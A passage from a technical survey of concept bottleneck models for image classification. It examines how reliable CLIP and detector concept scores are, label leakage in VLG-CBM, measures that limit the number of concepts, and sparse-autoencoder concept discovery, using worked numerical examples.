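Theory has mostly addressed whether concepts are useful to a classifier, which is a separate question from whether they are true. In *A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets*, Luyten and van der Schaar (2024) argue that well-chosen concepts help a classifier learn from fewer examples and perform better on images unlike those in training. They describe a concept set by two properties. Expressiveness is roughly how much of what determines the class the concepts can represent. Model-aware inductive bias is roughly how far the concepts steer a particular model towards some solutions over others.

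One method for choosing informative concepts that don't repeat one another produced bottlenecks that beat classifiers on the full embedding, particularly when training data was limited and when the setting changed. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MetaShift, which shows the same kinds of object in different contexts.

LaBo's results follow the same pattern: the choice of GPT-3 model mattered on ImageNet with one training image per class but not with the full training set. Accuracy with few labelled images is therefore a more sensitive test of a concept list than the full-data accuracy most papers report. It still doesn't show whether the concepts are true attributes of a class, because "cars" would score very well as a concept for "automobile".

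## Checking CLIP's concept scores against human labels (2022 to 2026)

Even when the concept list has no defects, the concept scores need checking. A label-free bottleneck treats CLIP's similarity between a photograph and "red wing" as evidence that the photograph shows a red wing. Researchers have compared CLIP's scores with human labels and found that the two agree only weakly. CLIP does worst at telling apart photographs of the same kind of object.

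### What a high similarity can mean

A CLIP similarity is hard to interpret by itself because the scores lie in a narrow range that differs between concepts. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) measured average similarities (multiplied by 100 here) for parts of birds and buildings. Bird photographs showing the named part averaged 15.58, while photographs of monuments lacking the named element, such as an arch, averaged 16.71. Using a cutoff of 16 for both would therefore tend to miss visible bird parts and detect building elements that aren't there.

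Each concept needs its own cutoff, and choosing one well takes labelled images. *CHOQOLATE* avoids the cutoff by rescaling each concept's scores so that the lowest on the training images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes scores comparable across concepts, but some training image will score 1 for "yellow wheels" even if none contains a wheel.

CLIP can also score a concept highly when only related concepts are visible. On a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, its "tail" score is high for photographs that show only a cat's face. Its scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are also strongly correlated on this dataset, but the correlation alone proves little. Cats and dogs have all three and cars have none, so the scores of perfect detectors would correlate too.

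CHOQOLATE merges such concepts instead of trying to separate them. Its first layer computes a few combined scores, called nodes, from the individual scores and from the minimum and maximum of each pair. Training on class labels then groups the concepts. One node collected "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine". An "animal parts" node describes what CLIP detected more fairly than a separate score for "tail", but a reader can't use it to determine whether the tail is visible. Merging can also be too coarse for the task. With eight nodes for the 200 bird species in CUB, accuracy was 34.2%, and the best competing method with eight dimensions reached only 35.8%.

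CLIP is also weak at attribute binding, which means attaching a property to the right object. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) showed that image-text models respond mostly to which words a caption contains and much less to how the words combine. A bird with a red head and black wings fits both "red" and "wing", so it may score nearly as high for "red wing" as a bird with red wings. Contrastive training does little to prevent this because the wrong captions in a batch nearly always differ from the right one in their words, so CLIP can find the match without learning which part "red" describes.

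*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the weakness to the comparison between images and texts, not to either embedding alone. If that is right, an image embedding can record that the head is red even though comparing it with the text embedding of "red wing" doesn't reveal this. A classifier trained on human labels could then recover concepts that CLIP's similarity scores miss.

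Newer encoders use different training objectives. SigLIP, for example, is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP is trained to compare each image with all the texts in a batch. Most mismatched captions still describe quite different pictures, so this change alone does little to teach an encoder to distinguish a red wing from a red head. Models that answer questions about images can do better. In the test by Baron and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4's vision model usually picked the right colour or shape for a bird's part when CLIP did not.

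### Agreement with human labels on three datasets

The broadest comparison is *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. Its researchers gave every model the same concept names, taken from datasets with human labels, so that poor lists could not explain poor results. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. Its 42 concepts give the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
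- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". The task is to predict the person's gender.
- CUB contains the 200 bird species, with the usual 112 concepts.

Before training any bottleneck, the researchers compared three sources of surrogate labels with the human ones. These were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. Precision is the share of "present" answers that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that the model finds. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over the concepts:

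| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's figures are better than a label-free method would likely achieve. To get yes-or-no answers from CLIP, the researchers trained a logistic regression on its embeddings for each concept, which requires concept labels.

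On Shapes3D, CLIP's predictions were also limited to the best-scoring option within each group, such as one floor colour out of ten. Picking at random within the groups would give a precision of about 0.12, so CLIP did better than chance and LLaVA-Phi3 did not. The researchers suggest that the artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images, since all three models must have seen many examples of colours and shapes. Weak binding, or difficulty connecting each colour with the right surface, may also contribute, because the same scene can have a red floor, a blue wall and a green object.

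CelebA's human labels are a less reliable standard. They include "attractive", "big lips" and "oval face", on which two people could easily disagree, so some of the mismatches between the labels and the models may not be errors by the models.

The high figures on CUB need the most caution. The prompt to LLaVA-Phi3 began by naming the species in the image ("This is an image of" followed by the species), so the model could answer from learned information about the species without using the image. Such answers would agree with CUB's labels because those labels describe species.

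The paper does not describe how the researchers prompted Grounding DINO on CUB. If they prompted it only with attributes of the correct species, it had little chance to report a wrong one, and the prompts would largely explain its precision of 0.97. The same detector reached only 0.56 on faces, although "eyeglasses" is surely easier to see than "buff underparts" or a "dagger beak". The CUB figures are therefore poor evidence that either model can detect bird parts.

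The tests also don't show what the best current models could do, because the researchers left out larger question-answering models due to their cost. Those models' answers would probably match people's more often than LLaVA-Phi3's did.

### What the weak labels do to trained bottlenecks

The researchers then trained bottlenecks on each kind of label and compared them with an ordinary CBM trained on human labels. They measured class predictions with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. For the concepts they report an area under a curve, also 1 at best. The table gives the class score and then the concept score:

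| Model and source of concept scores | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM, LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| LF-CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

LF-CBM nearly matched the human-labelled CBM at predicting birds and red pills, but its concept scores agreed far less with the human labels. On CelebA, all three label-free methods predicted gender slightly better than the CBM with human labels, but their concepts were much worse. The class scores therefore did not show that the concepts were poor.

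The paper describes the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.25 would then mean that images without a concept usually scored higher than images with it, which is unlikely to happen on average across so many models. The figures look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. The gap between human and surrogate labels is large under either reading, but it isn't safe to conclude that the CLIP-based concepts were worse than random.

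LaBo's low class score on CUB is probably weak evidence about its concepts, because it was the only model whose backbone had not already learned to classify bird species. The label-free methods also did worse on CUB than in their original papers, where they used between 370 and several thousand concepts instead of 112. The researchers suspect that longer lists keep more class information even when the concepts mean nothing, which fits the results with random words.

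They also measured leakage by sorting the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then training two simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on. One classifier used the human labels and the other used the bottleneck's scores. The leakage measure is the average advantage of the bottleneck's scores over the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.41 for the human-labelled CBM, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for LF-CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the CBM trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. Human concept labels evidently don't prevent leakage, but most of the models without them leaked more. On CUB, leakage was at most 0.02 for all four models without human concept labels. This is weak evidence that they avoid leakage, because CUB's species-level labels nearly identify the species by themselves and leave the bottleneck little room to beat them.

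Another measure was whether each learned concept carried information about just one true concept, with 1 as a perfect score. The human-labelled CBM scored between 0.74 and 0.99 on the three datasets, and the two CLIP-based models scored between 0.18 and 0.29. On CelebA, the concepts the CLIP-based models mixed up most included "goatee" and "no beard". These contradict each other, but CLIP probably places the phrases close together because both are about beards.

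### The same class with and without the concept

In most datasets, an image that lacks a concept also belongs to a different class. If CLIP scores "tail" high on cats and low on cars, it could be recognising either tails or cats. To tell which, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared images of the same class that differ in whether the part is visible. They use the term "concept hallucination" for a score that wrongly indicates that a concept is present or absent.

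Each test used a concept and two classes, one that normally has the concept and one that doesn't. It took three random sets of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class. CLIP's similarity to the concept was averaged over each set, and the draw was repeated ten times. The concepts were parts of birds in CUB, parts of everyday objects in ImageNet, and architectural elements in MonumAI, a collection of monuments. Human annotations recorded which parts were present.

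| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the set without the concept had the higher average score. On birds it was 50%, the same as chance. These rates compare averages over sets of images, so they aren't error rates for single photographs. But averaging should make a real difference easier to see, so the scores are probably unreliable for single photographs too.

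CLIP's concept scores depended far more on the image's class than on whether the part was visible. On ImageNet, hiding the part lowered the average score by 0.17, and switching to a class without the part lowered it by another 4.36. A bottleneck that uses these scores will seem to detect parts correctly as long as each part is visible in images of its class. It will make errors when a tail is out of the frame or a beak is hidden, which are the cases where a person would want to check the explanation.

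The test is biased against CLIP because photographs with a part missing are more often close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say raises their scores. A fairer set of photographs might show a larger gap between present and absent parts. The test also covers only whether a part is visible, which should be easier to judge than its colour or shape.

### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a remedy called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It splits the CLIP score into a part that comes from the concept itself and a part from its surroundings.

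The split relies on the structure of CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. This network divides an image into patches and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads that pass information between patches. The final image embedding is a sum of contributions from every head and patch, plus a remainder. The CLIP score is the dot product of this embedding with the text embedding, so it is also a sum:

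S(I, T) = Σ A(patch, layer, head) + ε

Here I is the image, T is the text, A is the contribution of one head at one patch, and ε is the remainder. Each head's contributions form a heatmap of the image. CHILI first smooths these heatmaps with a median filter, because vision transformers store general information about an image at a few patches whose positions are not meaningful.

It then gives each head a weight that reflects how well its heatmap matches outlines of concepts that people have drawn:

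w = average of (1 − e^(−α × IoU))

IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the strong part of the heatmap and the outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. α controls how quickly the weight w grows with the overlap. The object score adds up the smoothed contributions, each multiplied by its head's w, and the context score uses 1 − w instead.

Suppose there are two heads, α is 5, and the average overlap is 0.5 for head A and 0.05 for head B. Their weights are then 0.92 and 0.22. Head A responds to the tail and head B to cats in general. These are invented contributions to the score for "tail":

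| Photograph | Head A | Head B | CLIP score | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face only | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Whole cat with tail | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The CLIP scores are the same, but the object score is twice as high for the cat with a visible tail.

The improvement in real images is much smaller. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested how well each score separates images of a class with the concept from images of the same class without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

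| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score over all heads | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct, an earlier remedy | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI's object score | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI did best on all three datasets, but on birds it was barely better than guessing or the earlier remedy. Its heatmaps matched the outlines of concepts in ImageNet only slightly better, with an average overlap of 47.7% versus 46.2%.

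Several simplifications may explain why so much of the problem remains. Each head gets one weight for all concepts, although a head might track tails well and ears badly. The method also ignores how earlier layers affect later ones. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate object from context.

Using the object score in a bottleneck lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. CHILI needs no further training of CLIP, but it does need images with outlined concepts to set the weights, and CLIP was originally used to avoid collecting such annotations.

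### Replacing CLIP with SigLIP

A newer encoder might score concepts better without any correction. Javadi and colleagues trained their stage-by-stage version of LF-CBM with either CLIP or SigLIP as the teacher and kept everything else the same. SigLIP raised accuracy on every dataset. With ten stages, accuracy averaged over the stages rose from 68.7% to 68.8% on CIFAR-100, from 62.4% to 65.3% on CUB and from 47.2% to 48.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

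They also tested whether the concept neurons still matched their names. Much as in CLIP-Dissect, they compared each neuron's activations on the test images with CLIP's scores for every concept in the list. The neuron passed if its own name was among the five best matches. The pass rates, in percent, were:

| Teacher | CIFAR-100, 5 stages | CIFAR-100, 10 stages | CUB, 5 stages or fewer | CUB, 10 stages | CUB, 20 stages |
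|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.6 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| SigLIP | 87.7 | 87.0 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 49.4 |

Neurons trained on SigLIP's scores usually matched CLIP's scores better than neurons trained on CLIP's own scores did, though they did worse on birds with 20 stages. This result is more interesting than it would be if the neurons had also been graded against SigLIP's scores. It suggests that SigLIP gives a cleaner training signal, at least for concepts on which the two encoders agree.

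The grading is circular, though, because it uses CLIP scores as ground truth. Suppose a test set has 20 photographs of cardinals, and the crest is visible in 12. If CLIP and SigLIP both give all 20 a high score for "a red crest", a neuron that responds to every cardinal gets a perfect grade, but a person would find it wrong on eight. Both encoders learned from images paired with web text, so they are likely to share errors of this kind.

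Other checks on label-free models have the same weakness. LF-CBM's last filter keeps a neuron if it agrees with CLIP, and Sammani and colleagues judged the concepts of their CLIP-free model partly by their agreement with CLIP's. These checks can find a concept layer that failed to learn from its teacher, but not an error shared by the teacher and the model used to check it.

### Adding a few human labels

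*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a semi-supervised method that combines a limited number of human concept labels with unlabelled images. On 5,790 CUB test photographs and all 312 attributes, the method's scores were closer to the human labels than CLIP's were. Its scores for photographs of the same species were also more alike than CLIP's, and further from those of other species.

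This is weak evidence of better concepts, because a model that only recognised the species could produce both results on CUB.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a few fully labelled images with an image-text model in a method called VH-CBM. The method uses a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to predict labels for other images from the human labels of nearby images in the image-text model's embedding space. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, which can help people choose the most useful images to label next.

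Debole and colleagues report that their method predicts concepts more accurately than bottlenecks that rely on image-text models alone, even with human labels for only 1% of the data, which would be 48 of CUB's 4,800 training images. Its concept scores were also better calibrated, meaning that concepts given a probability of 80% were present closer to 80% of the time.

This greatly reduces the labelling work, but which images share a label still depends on the embedding space. If a photograph of a cardinal from behind lies close to photographs of cardinals with visible crests, the method may label it "red crest" too. Labels for a few such photographs would help most, but a random 1% of the data may not include any.

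## Detector labels and limits on the number of concepts (2024 to 2026)

Collecting human labels, even for 1% of the images, brings back some of the cost that label-free bottlenecks were meant to avoid. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) kept the labelling automatic but replaced CLIP with an object detector, which has to locate a concept in the image. They also argued that bottlenecks should be compared only when they use the same number of concepts per class, because random concepts do much worse when each class can use just a few. De Santis and colleagues later found that the detector labels revealed the class, and that limiting the number of concepts did not prevent this.

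### From boxes to yes-or-no labels

VLG-CBM starts from a list of visual features for each class, which Srivastava and colleagues generated with a language model in the same way as LF-CBM's. The detector, Grounding DINO, takes an image and some phrases and returns boxes, each with a matching phrase and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers discard boxes with a confidence below 0.15. An image gets the label 1 for a concept such as "a red crest" if a box for it remains, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also remove concepts without a box in any training image, to exclude phrases that no picture can show, such as "loud music", which LF-CBM had used.

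The concept layer takes features from a frozen backbone and learns to predict these labels, with extra weight on the rare positive ones. The researchers crop some training images to one randomly chosen box and label only that box's concept as present, so that the neuron for "a red crest" also learns from close-ups. A sparse final layer then learns from class labels, as in LF-CBM.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's human labels at three confidence cutoffs, averaging over concepts:

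| Cutoff | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 |
| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 |

They consider the precision sufficient and the recall very high. However, raising the confidence cutoff removed about an eighth of the correct labels without improving precision, so the removed boxes were about as likely to be right as those that remained. The detector's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether the feature is present, at least in this range. A detector that drew a box for nearly every phrase would produce the same pattern.

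Classification accuracy on CUB also barely changed with the cutoff. It was 75.73% without cropped images and 75.83% when a fifth of the images were cropped.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved the theorem, described earlier, that a random concept layer can replace the original activations if it has enough concepts. They concluded that comparisons need to control how many concepts a class can use, and defined the number of effective concepts (NEC) for this purpose:

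NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes)

If three classes have 7, 5 and 3 non-zero weights, NEC is 5.

The earlier example with two-entry activations shows why random concepts work less well when the final layer has few weights. In that example, the final layer rebuilt the cardinal's class vector, (1, 3), from two random rows. With one weight per class, it could use only one row, and none of the three rows points in exactly the same direction as (1, 3).

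This hardly matters in two dimensions, because the row (1, 2) comes close. It matters a lot in the 1,024 dimensions of the CLIP model that Srivastava and colleagues used, where the best five of 1,024 random rows typically capture only about 5% of a class vector's squared length. Five real features could capture much more, since people can often recognise a bird from its crest, beak and a few other parts.

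To reach a given NEC, the researchers train the final layer with a series of penalty strengths, choose the version closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the number is exact. They report accuracy at NEC 5, which they consider few enough concepts for a person to check. They also report the average accuracy at NEC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. With the CLIP backbone, the results in percent were as follows, with accuracy at NEC 5 first and the average second:

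| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.55 / 77.45 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 25.37 / 40.13 | 18.04 / 39.63 |
| Yan and colleagues' short lists | 53.72 / 69.02 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 3.77 / 26.65 |
| LaBo | 78.69 / 82.05 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 24.27 / 45.53 |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 / 85.43 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 52.88 / 62.24 |
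| VLG-CBM | 88.55 / 88.63 | 65.73 / 66.48 | 60.38 / 66.03 | 59.74 / 62.70 |

VLG-CBM did best on every dataset. Its largest leads at NEC 5, 51 to 57 points, are over the short-list method on CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet. That method is at a severe disadvantage because it uses a dense final layer, so at NEC 5 it has only five concepts in total to distinguish 100 or more classes. The comparison with LaBo is also imperfect, because the researchers replaced its final layer with a sparse one. LF-CBM is the fairest competitor, and VLG-CBM's lead over it at NEC 5 ranges from 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 29 on CUB.

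The random directions did much worse at NEC 5 than on average, as the theory predicts. Srivastava and colleagues therefore consider accuracy at NEC 5 a good measure of the semantic information in a concept layer. Their second set of results, with backbones other than CLIP, gives a reason to doubt this. These are the accuracies at NEC 5:

| Concept layer | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
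| Random directions | 68.91 | 17.57 | 41.49 |
| LF-CBM | 53.51 | 37.65 | 60.30 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 | 41.92 | 73.15 |

On CUB, random directions beat LF-CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The backbone was the ResNet-18 already trained to classify the 200 bird species, with 76.70% accuracy. Its activations for one species presumably lie close together and far from those of other species, so even a few random directions can separate many species. The result shows that random concepts can still score well at a low NEC when the backbone was already trained on the classes, not that LF-CBM's concepts are worse than meaningless ones.

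### Whether five concepts explain a decision

A low NEC also helps make explanations complete, a benefit that doesn't depend on random concepts. Many papers explain a decision by listing the five concepts that contributed most, even if the model used hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each class and counting how many predictions changed. This changed 49.21% of predictions for LF-CBM, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for the short lists. It changed 0.12% for VLG-CBM, because that model already had only about five weights per class.

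Even in LF-CBM, whose final layer is sparse by design, half of the decisions on birds depended on concepts outside the five strongest for the class.

VLG-CBM's explanations also rarely rely on missing features. On CUB, concepts marked "NOT", such as "NOT a red crest", made up 0.56% of the five largest contributions per image, compared with 23.10% for LF-CBM. People may find it easier to check a feature that is present than one that is missing. But these results measure only how short the explanations are and how often they rely on missing features, not whether they name the right features.

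### Labels that give away the class

With the ResNet-18 on CUB, VLG-CBM's accuracy was 75.79% at NEC 5 and averaged 75.82% over NEC values up to 30. Srivastava and colleagues present this flat curve as a strength, but it is also suspicious, because thirty features of a bird should help more than five. De Santis and colleagues traced the problem to how the detector labels the images.

For each image, the detector searches only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. It looks for "a red crest" in a photograph of a cardinal but not in one of a blue jay, which automatically gets a 0 for that concept. A bird that does have a red crest also gets a 0 if the list for its class omits the crest. De Santis and colleagues call this class-conditioned annotation and point out that learning a concept whose positive labels all come from one class is nearly the same as learning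 the class.

Suppose that two phrases, "a red crest" and the meaningless "bird pizza", are on the list for cardinals only. The detector draws a box for "bird pizza" on most bird photographs, perhaps around the whole bird. The invented figures are the share of images with the label 1:

| Phrase | Cardinals | Blue jays, own list only | Blue jays, every phrase checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red crest | 95% | 0% | 5% |
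| bird pizza | 90% | 0% | 90% |

With class-conditioned labels, "bird pizza" separates the two species almost as well as "a red crest" does. A neuron that learns either label becomes a cardinal detector, and the final layer needs only one weight to use it. When the detector checks every phrase on every image, "bird pizza" no longer helps. Phrases on several lists reveal less about the class. But if "black wings" is on the lists for 20 species, its label still marks a group of 20, and a few such groups can identify a species.

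De Santis and colleagues tested this with random words of three to eight letters from an English word list. They put "bird" in front of each word so that the detector would find at least some of the phrases. They kept the number of phrases and their assignment to species the same, and ran the official VLG-CBM code. Accuracy on CUB came close to the original network's 76.67% with about 1.5 concepts per prediction, and real concepts did no better. In this set-up, neither the words nor the number of concepts had much effect on accuracy.

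They then had the detector check every phrase on every image. Accuracy fell for both real concepts and random words, then rose again as the model used more concepts. Real concepts beat random words only slightly, and only when predictions used few concepts. The corrected model reached 69.12% with about five concepts per prediction, almost the same as the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues got from random directions at NEC 5 on what appears to be the same backbone. The two studies count concepts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of VLG-CBM's advantage on CUB came from the labelling shortcut.

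The shortcut was meant to save computation. Grounding DINO accepts at most 256 tokens (word pieces) of text at a time, so a long concept list takes several passes per image. De Santis and colleagues estimate that checking every concept on every ImageNet image would take about 300 GPU-days.

The leak also affects the other evidence for VLG-CBM. LF-CBM scores every concept on every image, so it can't use the same shortcut, and part of VLG-CBM's lead over it probably comes from class information. Srivastava and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two explanations for an image was more reasonable. On a scale where 3 means no preference, VLG-CBM scored 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against the short lists.

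Class-conditioned labels could produce such a preference even if the neurons don't detect parts. If the neurons that signal "cardinal" are labeled with phrases that a language model wrote about cardinals, the explanation for a correctly classified cardinal will nearly always sound right. For the same reason, the published images that activate a neuron most will nearly always seem to match its label.

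Another experiment suggests that the boxes did not stop the concept scores from depending on the background. Srivastava and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds, which pastes CUB birds onto photographs of other places. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, and the original network's fell from 76.70% to the same 69.83%. They conclude that the bottleneck does not hurt generalisation. But VLG-CBM's final layer uses only the concept scores, so the new backgrounds must have changed those scores enough to change predictions, even though the concepts describe wings and beaks. This sensitivity to background probably comes from the frozen backbone.

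### The number of contributing concepts

De Santis and colleagues also count concepts differently. NEC limits the number of weights per class, so it limits the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC 5 allows at most 15 concepts. But photographs of the same class can call for different concepts, even if each photograph needs only a few. ImageNet's pineapples include peeled ones and ones growing in a field.

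Their measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), is the number of concepts needed to reach a set share τ of the total contribution to a class, averaged over all images and classes. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight for that class, and the largest contributions are counted first. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 95%.

Suppose a class has six non-zero weights and one image gives these contributions, which add up to 10:

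| Concept | Contribution | Running total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Third | 0.5 | 9.5 | 95% |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 9.8 | 98% |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99% |
| Sixth | 0.1 | 10 | 100% |

NEC is six, and NCC is three because the first three concepts reach exactly 95%. On another photograph of the same class, the sixth concept might contribute 8 and the first only 0.1. NCC could still be three, even though a different concept dominates. If τ is 100%, NCC counts every concept with a non-zero weight and equals NEC, assuming no concept score is exactly zero.

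NCC is the looser limit. In De Santis and colleagues' own bottleneck for seven kinds of skin lesion, 47 concepts had a non-zero weight at NCC 5 and 29 at NEC 5, and accuracy was 3.4 points higher at NCC 5. On CUB and ImageNet, which have many more classes, the gain was about one point. They attribute the difference to the richer vocabulary. The extra concepts may also let more class information through, and the two effects can't be separated by measuring accuracy.

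The remaining 5% can also affect which class the model predicts. In the example, the three concepts that NCC leaves out contribute 0.5 in total. If the runner-up class is only 0.3 behind, they may decide the prediction, and a reader who saw only the top three concepts would not know it.

### What a limit on concepts leaves open

On the project's page, Srivastava and colleagues write that controlling NEC limits information leakage, "as suggested by the theory". The theory covers random, untrained concept layers. It doesn't limit how much information a single trained score can carry, and in principle one score can distinguish any number of classes.

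A model can be almost perfectly accurate with a single concept whose score has nothing to do with its name. Suppose the 200 bird species are numbered from 1 to 200, and the score s for "a red crest" equals the number of the species in the photograph, give or take a small error. With one weight per class, the final layer can give species c the score 2c × s − c². This equals s² − (s − c)², so the species whose number is closest to s always gets the highest score. If s is 2.1, species 1, 2 and 3 score 3.2, 4.4 and 3.6, and the model correctly predicts species 2.

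Ordinary training won't produce a score this extreme, but class-conditioned labels push a concept layer toward one, and the random-word test shows how far they can push it.

A limit controls how many scores a person has to read and how many weak signals the final layer can combine. Its effect on random concepts was clearest in De Santis and colleagues' own bottleneck, which GPT-4.1 labels without regard to class. That bottleneck was more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of three to five, but about equally accurate with either from an NCC of about ten upwards. If the same holds for other bottlenecks, accuracy at most of the levels that Srivastava and colleagues average, which run up to NEC 30, is weak evidence about the concepts.

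Even at low NCC, random words give accuracy far above chance. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting NCC is not enough to eliminate leakage, and suggest that adding bottleneck layers might reduce it. The high scores may be partly because a labelling model doesn't answer at random when given a random phrase. If it tends to find "bird pizza" on round, reddish birds, for example, the label carries information about shape and colour even though the phrase is meaningless. Species information in the backbone probably helps too, as it did with random directions.

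Measures that compare information directly do not require counting weights. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two such measures, which match the definition of leakage given earlier, one for extra information about the class and one for extra information about other concepts. In a single training run, an ordinary CBM scored 0.0523 on the first and 0.0124 on the second, where zero means no leakage.

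A design called ECBM had leakage scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000 in the same comparison, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't show that a model bases its decision on the concepts. Computing these measures also requires the true concept values, which most label-free datasets lack.

A concept layer can also be unfaithful without leaking. Schmalwasser and colleagues, whose tests include VLG-CBM, stress that the faults they find in concept scores persist without leakage. Where a model supplies the concept labels, they trace these faults to systematic errors, which don't cancel out over many images. The automatic zeros in VLG-CBM's labels are errors of this kind. If the language model left the crest off a species' list, the "red crest" neuron is trained to treat the crest as absent in every photograph of that species, and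 more photographs reinforce the error.

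## Concepts found by sparse dictionaries and named afterwards (2024 to 2026)

Most label-free bottlenecks start with a list of words and then look for something in the backbone that matches each one. If the backbone doesn't detect a listed property, the concept layer learns something else under that name. Since 2024, several groups have instead started by finding directions in activation space that the backbone uses, then looked for a word or phrase for each. This avoids many defects of pre-written lists, but a direction can still get the wrong name.

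### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Single neurons make poor concepts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. The dictionary therefore usually contains more directions than the activation has entries.

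An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

h = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + e)

â = W_D h + b

Here a is the activation, and b and e are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h holds one number per direction, which gives the strength of that direction in the image. The columns of W_D are the directions themselves, and â is the rebuilt activation. Training needs no labels and minimises the average over all images of

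‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of h, and it pushes most of those entries to zero.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary holds the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offset b is zero and λ is 0.1. These are three ways to write the activation (1.2, 1.6):

| h | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
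|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, 1.95) | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The loss is lower when the third direction is used alone. The encoder can produce the 1.95 with the weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset e of −0.05, because 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.95. The last row also shows shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty that makes every active direction look slightly weaker than it is.

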